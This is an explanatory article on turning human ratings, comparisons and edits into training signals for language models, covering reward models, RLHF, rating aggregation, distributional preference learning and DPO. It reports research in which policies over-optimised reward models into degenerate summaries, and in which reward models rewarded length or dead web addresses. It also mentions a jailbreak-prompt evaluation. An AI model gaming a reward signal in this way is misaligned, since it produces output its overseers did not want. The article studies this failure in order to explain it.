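# How human feedback is turned into training signals for language models, and what the processing discards

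## What people say about a response and how it becomes a training signal

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This alone does not make it a good assistant. Predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Developers therefore collect people's judgments of the model's responses and then adjust the model to fit them. People give these judgments as ratings, choices, comments, highlights and corrections, which training cannot use directly. Training changes the numbers inside a model, called its weights, and this requires either a score or a text to make more or less likely. Developers have to convert the judgments into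 one of these forms, and the conversion usually loses part of what the person gave.

In an invented example, someone asks a model how to get a bloodstain out of a cotton sheet and receives two responses. Response A is "Great question! Blot the stain first. Rinse it in hot water. Then wash the sheet as usual." Response B is "Use a stain remover and wash the sheet." The person marks A as "slightly better" and comments: "A gives me steps to follow, but hot water sets blood." They also highlight the sentence about hot water and supply a corrected version of A, with "hot" changed to "cold". The person has explained why they prefer A despite its mistake and has corrected that mistake, but they haven't given an opinion on "Great question!".

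### How training changes a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model has reached the third sentence of response A, and the words "Rinse it in hot water" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The probability of the sentence is the product of these, about 0.19. If "cold" had a probability of 0.3 in place of "hot" and the other numbers stayed the same, the corrected sentence would be half as likely. Whole responses have tiny probabilities (200 tokens at 0.8 each give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰), so training software works with logarithms, which turn the product into a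 sum.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, selected set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, each example pairs a prompt x with a target response y, and training adjusts the model's weights to make every token of the target more likely, by minimising the loss −log p(y | x). To apply this to human feedback, developers can train only on the responses that people marked as good. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, calls this feedback-based imitation learning. With response A as the target, the update makes "hot" more likely along with "Blot the stain first". Each token of the greeting also counts as much as any other token, because the loss has no term for what the person liked.

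Other methods use comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses that contractors had written, then asked the contractors to rank the resulting model's responses. They used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, they trained the language model, called the policy, with reinforcement learning. The policy wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and the update shifted the policy towards responses with higher scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually means this sequence.

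A policy that chases a score too hard will find responses that score well and read badly. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charged the policy for moving away from it. Leaving aside an extra term for ordinary web text, the policy maximises

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π the policy, π_ref the reference model and β a number that sets the strength of the charge. If the policy has made a response twice as likely as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is 0.69, and a β of 0.1 takes about 0.07 off the score. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hence the name KL penalty. It holds the policy near its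 starting point in general, and has no bearing on whether a particular change was one that people asked for.

### The forms of raw feedback

The simplest feedback is a number, such as a thumbs up or down, one to five stars, or separate scores for fluency and relevance. People can also rank several responses, explain in a comment what went wrong, mark the faulty words, or correct the text themselves. According to *Bridging the Gap*, the simpler formats are easier to collect and train on but contain less information.

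*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score does not show where a long response went wrong, so a low mark for factual accuracy leaves the reader to search thousands of words for the mistake. The team at NVIDIA instead collected comments of two to ten sentences, each beginning with a fixed phrase that graded the response from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". A separate group of annotators then edited the responses to fit the comments. This work is expensive, and the final data holds comments on 81,642 responses but corrected versions of only 14,461.

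Users also give unrequested feedback in their next message, when they rephrase the question, correct the model, complain without correcting it, or ask what it meant. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses a language model to find and sort such messages. Some are unsuitable for general training because they reflect one user's needs. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the model shouldn't learn to give everyone vegan pasta. The paper therefore uses a second model to judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users with the same question. A complaint may also have causes other than a bad answer, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines badly written prompts and refusals by the model as two such causes.

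### From a judgment to a change in the weights

The developer first decides which responses people will see. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers two responses at every turn of a conversation. The responses came at first from one lightly adapted model, later from a system that generated several candidates (most often 16) and selected among them with an early reward model, and finally from models trained with RLHF. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), researchers at Meta drew responses for their image-and-text data from a pool of recent models and changed the pool every week. They also had language models insert errors into good responses, then used the altered versions as the rejected responses in comparison pairs.

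The selection matters because a comparison is only relative. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, stresses that the "chosen" response is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. Response A beat a single line about stain remover. It would have lost to a response with the same steps and cold water, even if the person had applied the same standards.

The scale on which people record their judgments limits what they can express. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion dataset to the comments and edits, offered annotators six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and asked them to justify their choice in 10 to 50 words. Ouyang and colleagues instead had contractors rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Annotators'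 working habits also affect the grades. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one contractor, Scale AI, mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from another, Translated, tended to hedge. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators to be decisive, but Translated's annotators also had easier prompts, on which the responses may have differed less.

AI-written labels now supplement human ones on a large scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which assembled preference data for reward models, gave language models nearly the same guideline that its human annotators followed, along with up to eight labelled pairs as examples, and had the models label more pairs. Lambert reports that many newcomers to RLHF skip human data altogether, and that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. Wang and colleagues, who kept using human annotators, object that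 a model used as a judge tends to favour its own writing.

Dataset developers then clean and merge the judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* documents this step unusually well. Three to five people judge each pair. Wang and colleagues drop the pair if anyone finds neither response valid. Otherwise they keep the three scores that agree most, and drop the pair if these lie more than two points apart. They average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number. Suppose that, for the bloodstain pair, two people mark the first response, A, slightly better (−1) and one marks B slightly better (+1). The average is −0.33, which rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues publish pairs that score 0 but leave them out of reward-model training, so the two-to-one majority for A would have no effect on the model.

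Projects differ in how they turn a judgment of "slightly better" into a training signal. Bai and colleagues recorded the strength of each preference, then discarded the weakest grade and treated all the others as equal. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing feedback methods cheaply, treated every preference as equal, including the roughly 18% of human choices that were only "slightly better". The same click can therefore be discarded, counted as a full preference or kept as a score of −1. This choice matters more as models improve. *Llama 2* (2023) used more than a million comparisons, collected in 14 batches. Over those batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or could not decide rose dramatically, because the competing responses were both getting good.

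### What remains of the invented record

Training is the last step, and what a model can learn from it depends on the form of the record. The table shows five conversions of the bloodstain record. A local rewrite here means the original response paired with a version that changes only the criticised part. A weight edit directly calculates new values for some of the weights, without a training run.

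| Conversion | What enters the model's training or editing | What the conversion discards | What comes along uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the winner | The full text of A, as a target | B, the rating, the comment, the highlight, the correction | "hot"; "Great question!" |
| Preference pair | A as chosen, B as rejected | "Slightly", the comment, the highlight, the correction | Every difference between A and B, including the hot water, the greeting and the extra length |
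| Reward model score | One number per response, learned from this pair and many others | The same parts as for the pair, and then the link between a score and any single judgment | Any feature that helps to predict winners across the dataset, such as length |
| Local rewrite | The version with "cold" as chosen, the version with "hot" as rejected | B, and the fact that A won for its steps | Little from the comparison itself, since both versions share the greeting |
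| Weight edit | A change to selected weights, computed from the model's internal activity on many pairs | The wording of the record and everything particular to it | Any other difference that runs consistently through the pairs |

The last two columns show what each conversion discards and what it teaches that nobody intended. Both are worth checking in any such conversion, because fixing one may not fix the other. For example, supervised fine-tuning on A discards the person's correction and also teaches the model a greeting that the person never commented on. Training on the corrected version would keep the correction but still teach the greeting.

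Bai and colleagues ran into the second problem. They told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful and asked them to reward honest responses, but they did not expect much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that led nowhere. Although nobody wanted invented addresses, a pair in which such a response wins still counts as evidence in their favour, and neither a preference pair nor a score records that the link is dead.

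When Wang and colleagues trained a model to correct responses using the human edits in *HelpSteer3*, it often returned the original text unchanged. They suspect the token-by-token loss was the cause. Human editors leave most of a response alone, so a model that simply copies gets most of the tokens right. The corrected version of response A differs from the original in only one word out of seventeen, so a copy would match the other sixteen and still miss the correction. To address this, they added pairs in which the rejected response was an unchanged copy in half the cases and an edit that ignored the comments in the other half.

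### Why discarding can help and can harm

People do not reliably repeat their own judgments, which is a good reason to discard some of those judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether users like responses that draw on stored details about their lives. Ten of its participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They favoured the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then built and tested their reward model on only the strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one response.

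That is a large cut to base on so little evidence. The percentages represent 34 of 46 strong preferences and 17 of 29 slight ones, and chance could produce a gap of that size in so small a sample. The scale also had a middle option, "about the same", so a person who didn't repeat a slight preference may have chosen that rather than reversed it. The general worry is still sound, because people also disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If every label were treated as certain, the model would learn from many judgments that reflect only a person's mood or attention at the time. Averaging over several judges removes some of this noise.

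Averaging works when errors are scattered, but it does harm when most people share a mistake and one person knows better. Wang and colleagues looked through early comments for *HelpSteer3* and concluded that outlying judgments tended to be wrong, which is plausible for most prompts. They also report very high agreement in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they credit this partly to removing outliers and pairs with large disagreements, so the figure isn't evidence that the removed judgments were mistaken.

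Suppose five people judge the bloodstain pair. Four do not know that hot water sets blood, and mark A as better (−2). The fifth knows this and marks B as better (+2). The merging rule keeps three of the four matching scores and drops the fifth person's as an outlier, so the pair goes into training as a clear win for A. An editor could have checked the fifth judgment in a minute if the comment had been attached, but the score alone looks the same as a careless click.

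## Ratings of summaries reduced to a single score

Many reward models follow the design of one that OpenAI built in 2020 to judge summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how the researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Reddit users often end long posts with their own short summaries, which a model could learn to imitate. But Stiennon and colleagues argued that imitation treats an invented fact as no worse than a badly chosen synonym, and teaches the model the poor summaries along with the good ones. They therefore paid people to compare summaries, and trained a reward model to predict which one people would choose.

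### How people compared the summaries

*Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's shorter account of the project, says that about 80 contractors compared summaries. For each comparison, a contractor read two summaries and wrote down what they took each one to mean before reading the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might have missed. The contractor then read the post and rated their confidence that one summary was better on a nine-point scale. As numbers, the scale runs from −4 (sure that the second is better) through 0 (no preference) to +4 (sure that the first is better). The instructions listed six qualities in decreasing order of weight, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. Contractors could also explain their decisions on the website.

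The published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. Most were labeled by only one person, although 10–20% of each contractor's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could check contractors against each other. On the training data, two contractors agreed 72% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels for a pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair, because that gave them more pairs.

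### From a choice to a score

The reward model began as a copy of a model that had already learned to imitate the Reddit summaries. Stiennon and colleagues added a final layer that outputs one number, r, for a post and a summary. To connect these numbers to people's choices they used a standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

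If A and B have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises A's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues could therefore shift the scores after training, and they did so to give the summaries by Reddit users an average of 0.

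Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all pairs. Suppose a person chose A, but the reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.0. The predicted chance of A winning is σ(−0.6), or 35%, and the loss is 1.04. The update raises A's score and lowers B's, both in proportion to 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Once A leads by two points, this factor falls to 0.12, so most of the change during training comes from pairs that the model still gets wrong.

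A large gap between two scores means that people consistently choose one summary over the other, not that they strongly prefer it. If 90% of people would pick A, the best-fitting gap is log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, whether they love A or find it marginally better. Most pairs have only one label, so the model has to estimate this consistency from other pairs that look similar.

Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. The larger of their two main reward models (6.7 billion parameters) scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it attributed an action to the wrong person, the same model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time.

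Other tests found that the reward models had an unintended tendency to give higher scores to longer summaries and sometimes to summaries with odd additions. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised its score from the smaller reward model (1.3 billion parameters) about two times in three. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships or relationship advice, so good summaries probably ended with a question often enough for the model to learn the association. The larger model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time.

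### Training the policy, and training it too far

In the last stage, Stiennon and colleagues trained the policy on these scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy received a score only after completing a summary, with no information about how each word had affected it. Each run covered a million summaries, and the KL penalty used the imitation-trained model as its reference.

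People then compared the policies' summaries with those by the Reddit users. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries 61% of the time, and those of an imitation-trained model ten times its size 43% of the time. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 70% of the time, or 65% after a statistical correction for length. That policy also did well on news articles, though its training on human feedback had included none. It nearly matched a model of the same size that had learned from news summaries. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to have contractors spend as many hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate as they had spent on comparisons, so the results don't show that comparisons are a better use of people's time than demonstrations.

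The KL penalty turned out to be essential. Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of the reward model to train a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties, then asked people to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but further training led to over-optimisation, in which the reward model predicted continued improvement while people's actual preference for the summaries fell. Among the most heavily trained policies, higher scores went with summaries that people judged to be worse.

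OpenAI gives an example of a summary from an over-optimised policy. The original post was by a 28-year-old man asking whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", then complained about an obscene "policy" and ended with "pls". It has some connection with the post, but a person would reject it at a glance. The contractors had never rated anything like it, because their comparisons covered a fairly narrow range of ordinary summaries. Outside that range the reward model's scores were unreliable, and training moved the policy towards summaries whose scores were too high.

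Optimizing too hard for a score can also lower summary quality when the score doesn't come from human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries for high ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. The reward models trained on human feedback were better targets, but a policy could still optimize them too far.

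### What the score leaves out

The loss uses only which summary won each comparison, so a contractor who clicks +4 and one who clicks +1 send the same training signal. The scale also mixed confidence with strength of preference from the start. It asked about confidence, and someone can be completely sure that one summary is only slightly better.

Stiennon and colleagues did use the confidence ratings elsewhere. They chose between reward models by testing them on high-confidence comparisons only. They also tried removing the low-confidence comparisons from the training data, but this made the reward model less accurate, so those labels were still useful, though less so than the confident ones. This is evidence against discarding weak preferences, as Bai and colleagues did with their weakest grade, at least when each pair has only one label and the dataset is not very large.

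The single score also discards the contractors' reasons for their choices. In one example from the dataset, a woman planning her wedding is anxious about shopping for a dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary covers more of the post but says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which isn't quite what she wrote. The other is accurate but misses most of the point. Four contractors chose the first and three chose the second. They probably differed over how much accuracy matters compared with coverage, but the training signal records only a narrow preference for the first summary.

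Stiennon and colleagues found the contractors' explanations useful for checking a preference that looked like a mistake. On news articles, contractors had liked the first three sentences of an article better than the professionally written highlights. The researchers examined 20 comparisons in which this preference was strong, along with the explanations, and concluded that the contractors were right. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they included information that wasn't in the article. The reward model couldn't use the explanations because it had no input for them. It also had no input for the rater's identity, so it couldn't learn whether some raters were stricter about accuracy than others.

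### Ties, rankings and margins

Later projects kept the formula but changed how the ratings entered it. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, using about 21,500 comparisons between answers. When a person rated two answers as equally good, the researchers kept the pair and set the target to 50%. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the loss for such a pair as the average of the losses for a win by each answer. This loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls the scores together. Dropping the tie, as Wang and colleagues did with pairs that averaged to zero, would leave the scores to be determined by other pairs. Nakano and colleagues' website also collected additional annotations on each comparison, but they used only the overall verdict (better, worse or equal) in training.

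For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking of four to nine responses into all its pairs. At first they shuffled these pairs into one large dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it memorised its training examples and did worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass trained the model on the same text eight times. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out a second benefit, that a prompt with 36 pairs no longer counts for six times as much as a prompt with six. Splitting a ranking into pairs discards the distance between ranks, because first against second and first against ninth each count as one win, although the model can recover the order from the other pairs.

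Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much it mattered whose rankings they used. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. Ignoring who gave each ranking therefore made little difference for these contractors. But they mostly judged everyday writing, and OpenAI had picked them with a screening test, so they may have been more alike than the public is.

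Meta's *Llama 2* brought back the strength of preference. Its annotators chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and the loss became

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

where the margin m is larger for stronger grades. With a margin of 1, a winner that leads by one point incurs the same loss as a winner that is level with its rival and has no margin. The model therefore has to separate strongly preferred responses further. This made the helpfulness reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and a larger margin helped more. It also pushed the scores towards two extremes, with fewer in between.

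These methods date from 2021 to 2023, and practice has since changed. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's confidence, so people don't have to give grades. DPO uses the same pairs and the same Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. Language models now produce many of the labels, and some projects collect several human judgments for each pair.

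The basic reduction has lasted longer. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published methods of OpenAI's summarisation project, WebGPT, Bai and colleagues' assistant, Llama 2 and Llama 3. All five projects collected ratings on scales with many grades and, by this account, then converted them to two or three levels for the reward model, though Llama 2's margin makes it a partial exception.

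### Three raters who disagree

When several people judge the same pair, the conversion can decide which response wins. Suppose three raters use the nine-point scale, where a positive number favours A, and give +4, −1 and −1. The average is +0.67, which favours A, although two of the three raters prefer B. The table shows the result of applying five rules to these ratings.

| Rule | Target for "A preferred" | Response that training favours |
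|---|---|---|
| Count each rating as one win, as the loss of Stiennon and colleagues does | 1/3 | B, by 0.69 points |
| Take the majority label | 0 | B, by as much as other pairs allow |
| Average the ratings and keep only the sign | 1 | A, by as much as other pairs allow |
| Drop the weakest grade, as Bai and colleagues did, then count wins | 1 | A, by as much as other pairs allow |
| Drop pairs whose closest three ratings lie more than two points apart, as Wang and colleagues did | None | Neither |

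Dropping the weakest grade to reduce noise removes two of the three raters here and reverses the result. Adding a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss can't reverse it, because one comparison can push the scores apart with a force of at most 1, however large its margin. When A and B have equal scores, the two weak votes for B already push with a force of 0.5 each, or 1 in total, and any margin of their own would add to that. The vote for A can therefore shrink B's lead almost to nothing but never overturn it.

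Neither the average nor the majority is always correct. The lone rater may know something the others missed, as in the bloodstain example, and then A should win. If all three understood both summaries but have different tastes, and the developer wants to please most people, B should win.

### Getting more from graded ratings

Kagrecha and colleagues looked at what developers could gain by keeping the grades. In their example, two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, each have 60% approval. Yes-or-no answers would make the two look identical. A finer scale might show that opinions on abortion cluster at the extremes and opinions on traffic cluster near the middle.

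Their argument concerns estimating a whole population's ratings from those of a few people. The simple method takes the distribution of ratings in the sample and shifts it somewhat towards a typical distribution, to allow for the small sample. To estimate how many people would give −2 or lower, it counts how many in the sample did so, treating a −2 and a −5 alike. Yet the exact rating can tell us more about how others would rate if we know the person's habits. A −5 from a habitually harsh rater suggests little, while a −5 from someone who rarely goes below zero suggests that many others will also object. The simple method can discard more information as the scale gets finer, but it discards none when the answers are yes or no.

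To test this, Kagrecha and colleagues had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. One question asked how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives at holiday gatherings. The researchers split the crowdworkers into groups of 20 and 19, and used the first group's ratings to predict the distribution of ratings in the second. They compared the simple method with a small neural network that could learn how each person's ratings related to the other group's. They also merged points on the scale to create five-point and two-point versions of the data.

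On two-point ratings, the network needed about 17 people to match what the simple method achieved with 18. It needed about ten on the five-point scale, or 44% fewer, and 54% fewer on the 11-point scale. The researchers then had it predict only the share of people who would favor one side, which is closer to a reward model's target. The reductions fell to 29% on the five-point scale and 36% on the 11-point scale.

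The network must also be trained on ratings from the second group, which cost money. Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 items and 20 ratings for each, or 200,000 ratings in total. With the network, 14 ratings per item would be enough, plus 20 extra ratings on each of 1,000 training items. The total is then 160,000 ratings, a saving of 20%.

This may not carry over to language models. The crowdworkers answered survey questions instead of comparing two responses, and the researchers didn't train a reward model on the results. Every crowdworker also answered every question, while in large annotation projects each person sees only a small part of the work. With OpenAI's usual single label per comparison, there would have been nothing to combine. The method also depends on knowing who gave each rating, so a developer using it has to record the raters' identities as well as their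 grades.

### Raters with different aims

Better estimates of what people think don't determine what to do when people want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, passing mood or instructions. The reward model has to give each response one score regardless of hidden context, and they derived that score mathematically.

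The standard method provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

A hypothetical example shows how the Borda count differs from majority rule. Of 100 raters, 60 rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other two responses. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The Borda count therefore puts B first, although 60 of the 100 raters like A best. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these comparisons scores B about 0.3 points above A and predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, when the true figure is 60%.

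Without C, A would have won. A developer can therefore change the ranking of two responses by changing which other responses are compared with them, even if nobody's opinion changes. Raters can also change the ranking. If the 60 who like A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40% and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences.

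They worry most about a minority with a lot at stake. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that the information is worth 10 points to each of the low-income students, who make up 20% of users, and −1 point to each of the other users, because it annoys them. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but it still loses 80% of its comparisons.

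If people had instead scored each answer by its value to them, a model trained to predict the scores would have learned the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover this average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also found that when the hidden context acts like random error, of the same kind for every response, the ranking by comparisons matches the ranking by average value. Merging raters is therefore mostly safe if they want the same thing but make mistakes. The average isn't always better, since it gives most weight to the people with the most extreme views, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to them could be dangerous.

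They tested the theory on the data that Bai and colleagues had collected for Anthropic's assistant. Raters had judged about half the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and a reward model trained on all of them has no way to distinguish which rule applied to a given pair. The researchers paired a harmful response with a safe one for each of a set of "jailbreak" prompts, which people design to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The reward model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the one trained only on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the one trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response.

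Their remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score with a range of possible scores. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the loss when A beats B is

−log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap into a probability much as σ does. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. If both are 2, it should win only 64%. The model can thus account for inconsistent choices by widening the distribution for a response, and more data will not narrow it if the raters really disagree. A second version outputs a probability for each of several fixed scores.

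The wider distributions appeared where the theory predicted. In the version with means and standard deviations, the response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data. On the combined data it fell to 53%, although nothing in the model's input indicated that there were two sets of instructions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the distributions to choose more cautiously. They ranked each response by the score it had only a 1% chance of falling below. A harmful but helpful response has a high mean and a wide range, so this score is very low. With this rule, the version with fixed scores ranked the harmful response higher for 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, about half the rate of the ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from the cautious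 rule, because when the same version ranked responses by their mean, it preferred the harmful one for 32.1% of the prompts, more often than the ordinary model did. The researchers tested only the rankings and did not train a policy on them.

The same caution would lead a chatbot to leave out information about the Pell Grant, as the ordinary one did, even though that information helps a few students enormously. It mildly annoys the rest, so its scores also range widely, with the low scores coming from the annoyed students. A wide distribution shows that people disagree about a response, but a developer still has to find out who they are and why they disagree before deciding whether to avoid the response. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore suggest that developers read the responses with the widest distributions themselves before releasing a model.

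## The same preference pairs with and without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without RLHF's reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the method from the objective that RLHF maximises, so in theory both methods produce the same policy from the same pairs. In practice the policies often differ, and researchers still disagree about why.

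### From a penalised score to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the quantity that the policy maximises in RLHF, averaged over its own responses:

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

For any reward r, an exact formula gives the best possible policy:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the score. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula into the objective turns the average into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so no policy does better than π\*.

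The number β controls how strongly scores affect probabilities. If β is 0.1 and two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a response that scores 0.1 points higher becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. One that scores one point higher becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, because it covers every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

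r(x, y) = β log [ π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between their scores. Writing y₊ for the chosen response and y₋ for the rejected one, and putting the policy in training in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log [ π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x) ] − β log [ π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x) ] )

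This is the loss for training a reward model, with β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] as the score. This score, the policy's implicit reward, is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss for every pair is log 2, or about 0.693.

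### Which text the update changes

A DPO update pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen response, y₊, and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one, y₋, all with the same weight. That weight is β σ(r̂(y₋) − r̂(y₊)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. It starts at half of β and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out the weight could make the model's output degenerate.

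For the bloodstain pair, DPO raises the probability of "Great question!" and "hot" along with the useful steps, as supervised fine-tuning does. The second stage of RLHF doesn't use response A, because it updates the policy only on new responses that the policy generates. If one of these recommends cold water, the reward model can score it highly even though no rater has read it. But if the reward model has learned to favour greetings, it will also give a higher score to every response that contains one.

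DPO is much easier to run because it needs no new responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, also requires a critic, a model that estimates how well a response will score. RLHF with PPO therefore uses a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a critic, while DPO uses only the first two. The difference is smaller with newer reinforcement learning algorithms, which don't use a critic. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, describes DPO as the most widely adopted method of preference training and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency.

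The saving is largest when each response takes a lot of computation to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies DPO to research agents, which are models that take many steps to answer a question. Its developers had a fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, then paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring. This produced about 21,000 pairs, which they could train on without running the agent again.

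### When both responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two responses, not on how likely either of them is. Suppose β is 0.1, and training changes the log-probabilities of a pair as follows:

| Response | Before | After | Change | Implicit reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −20 | −25 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Rejected | −22 | −35 | −13 | −1.3 |

The chosen response now leads by 0.8 points, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to −log σ(0.8), or 0.371. But the chosen response is also e⁵, or about 148, times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had risen from −20 to −12 and the rejected one's had not changed.

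The probability lost by these two responses must go to others, but it is only about two billionths. The greater concern is that the same weights produce every response, so an update that lowers the probability of the chosen response can also lower the probability of similar responses and raise that of responses nobody compared.

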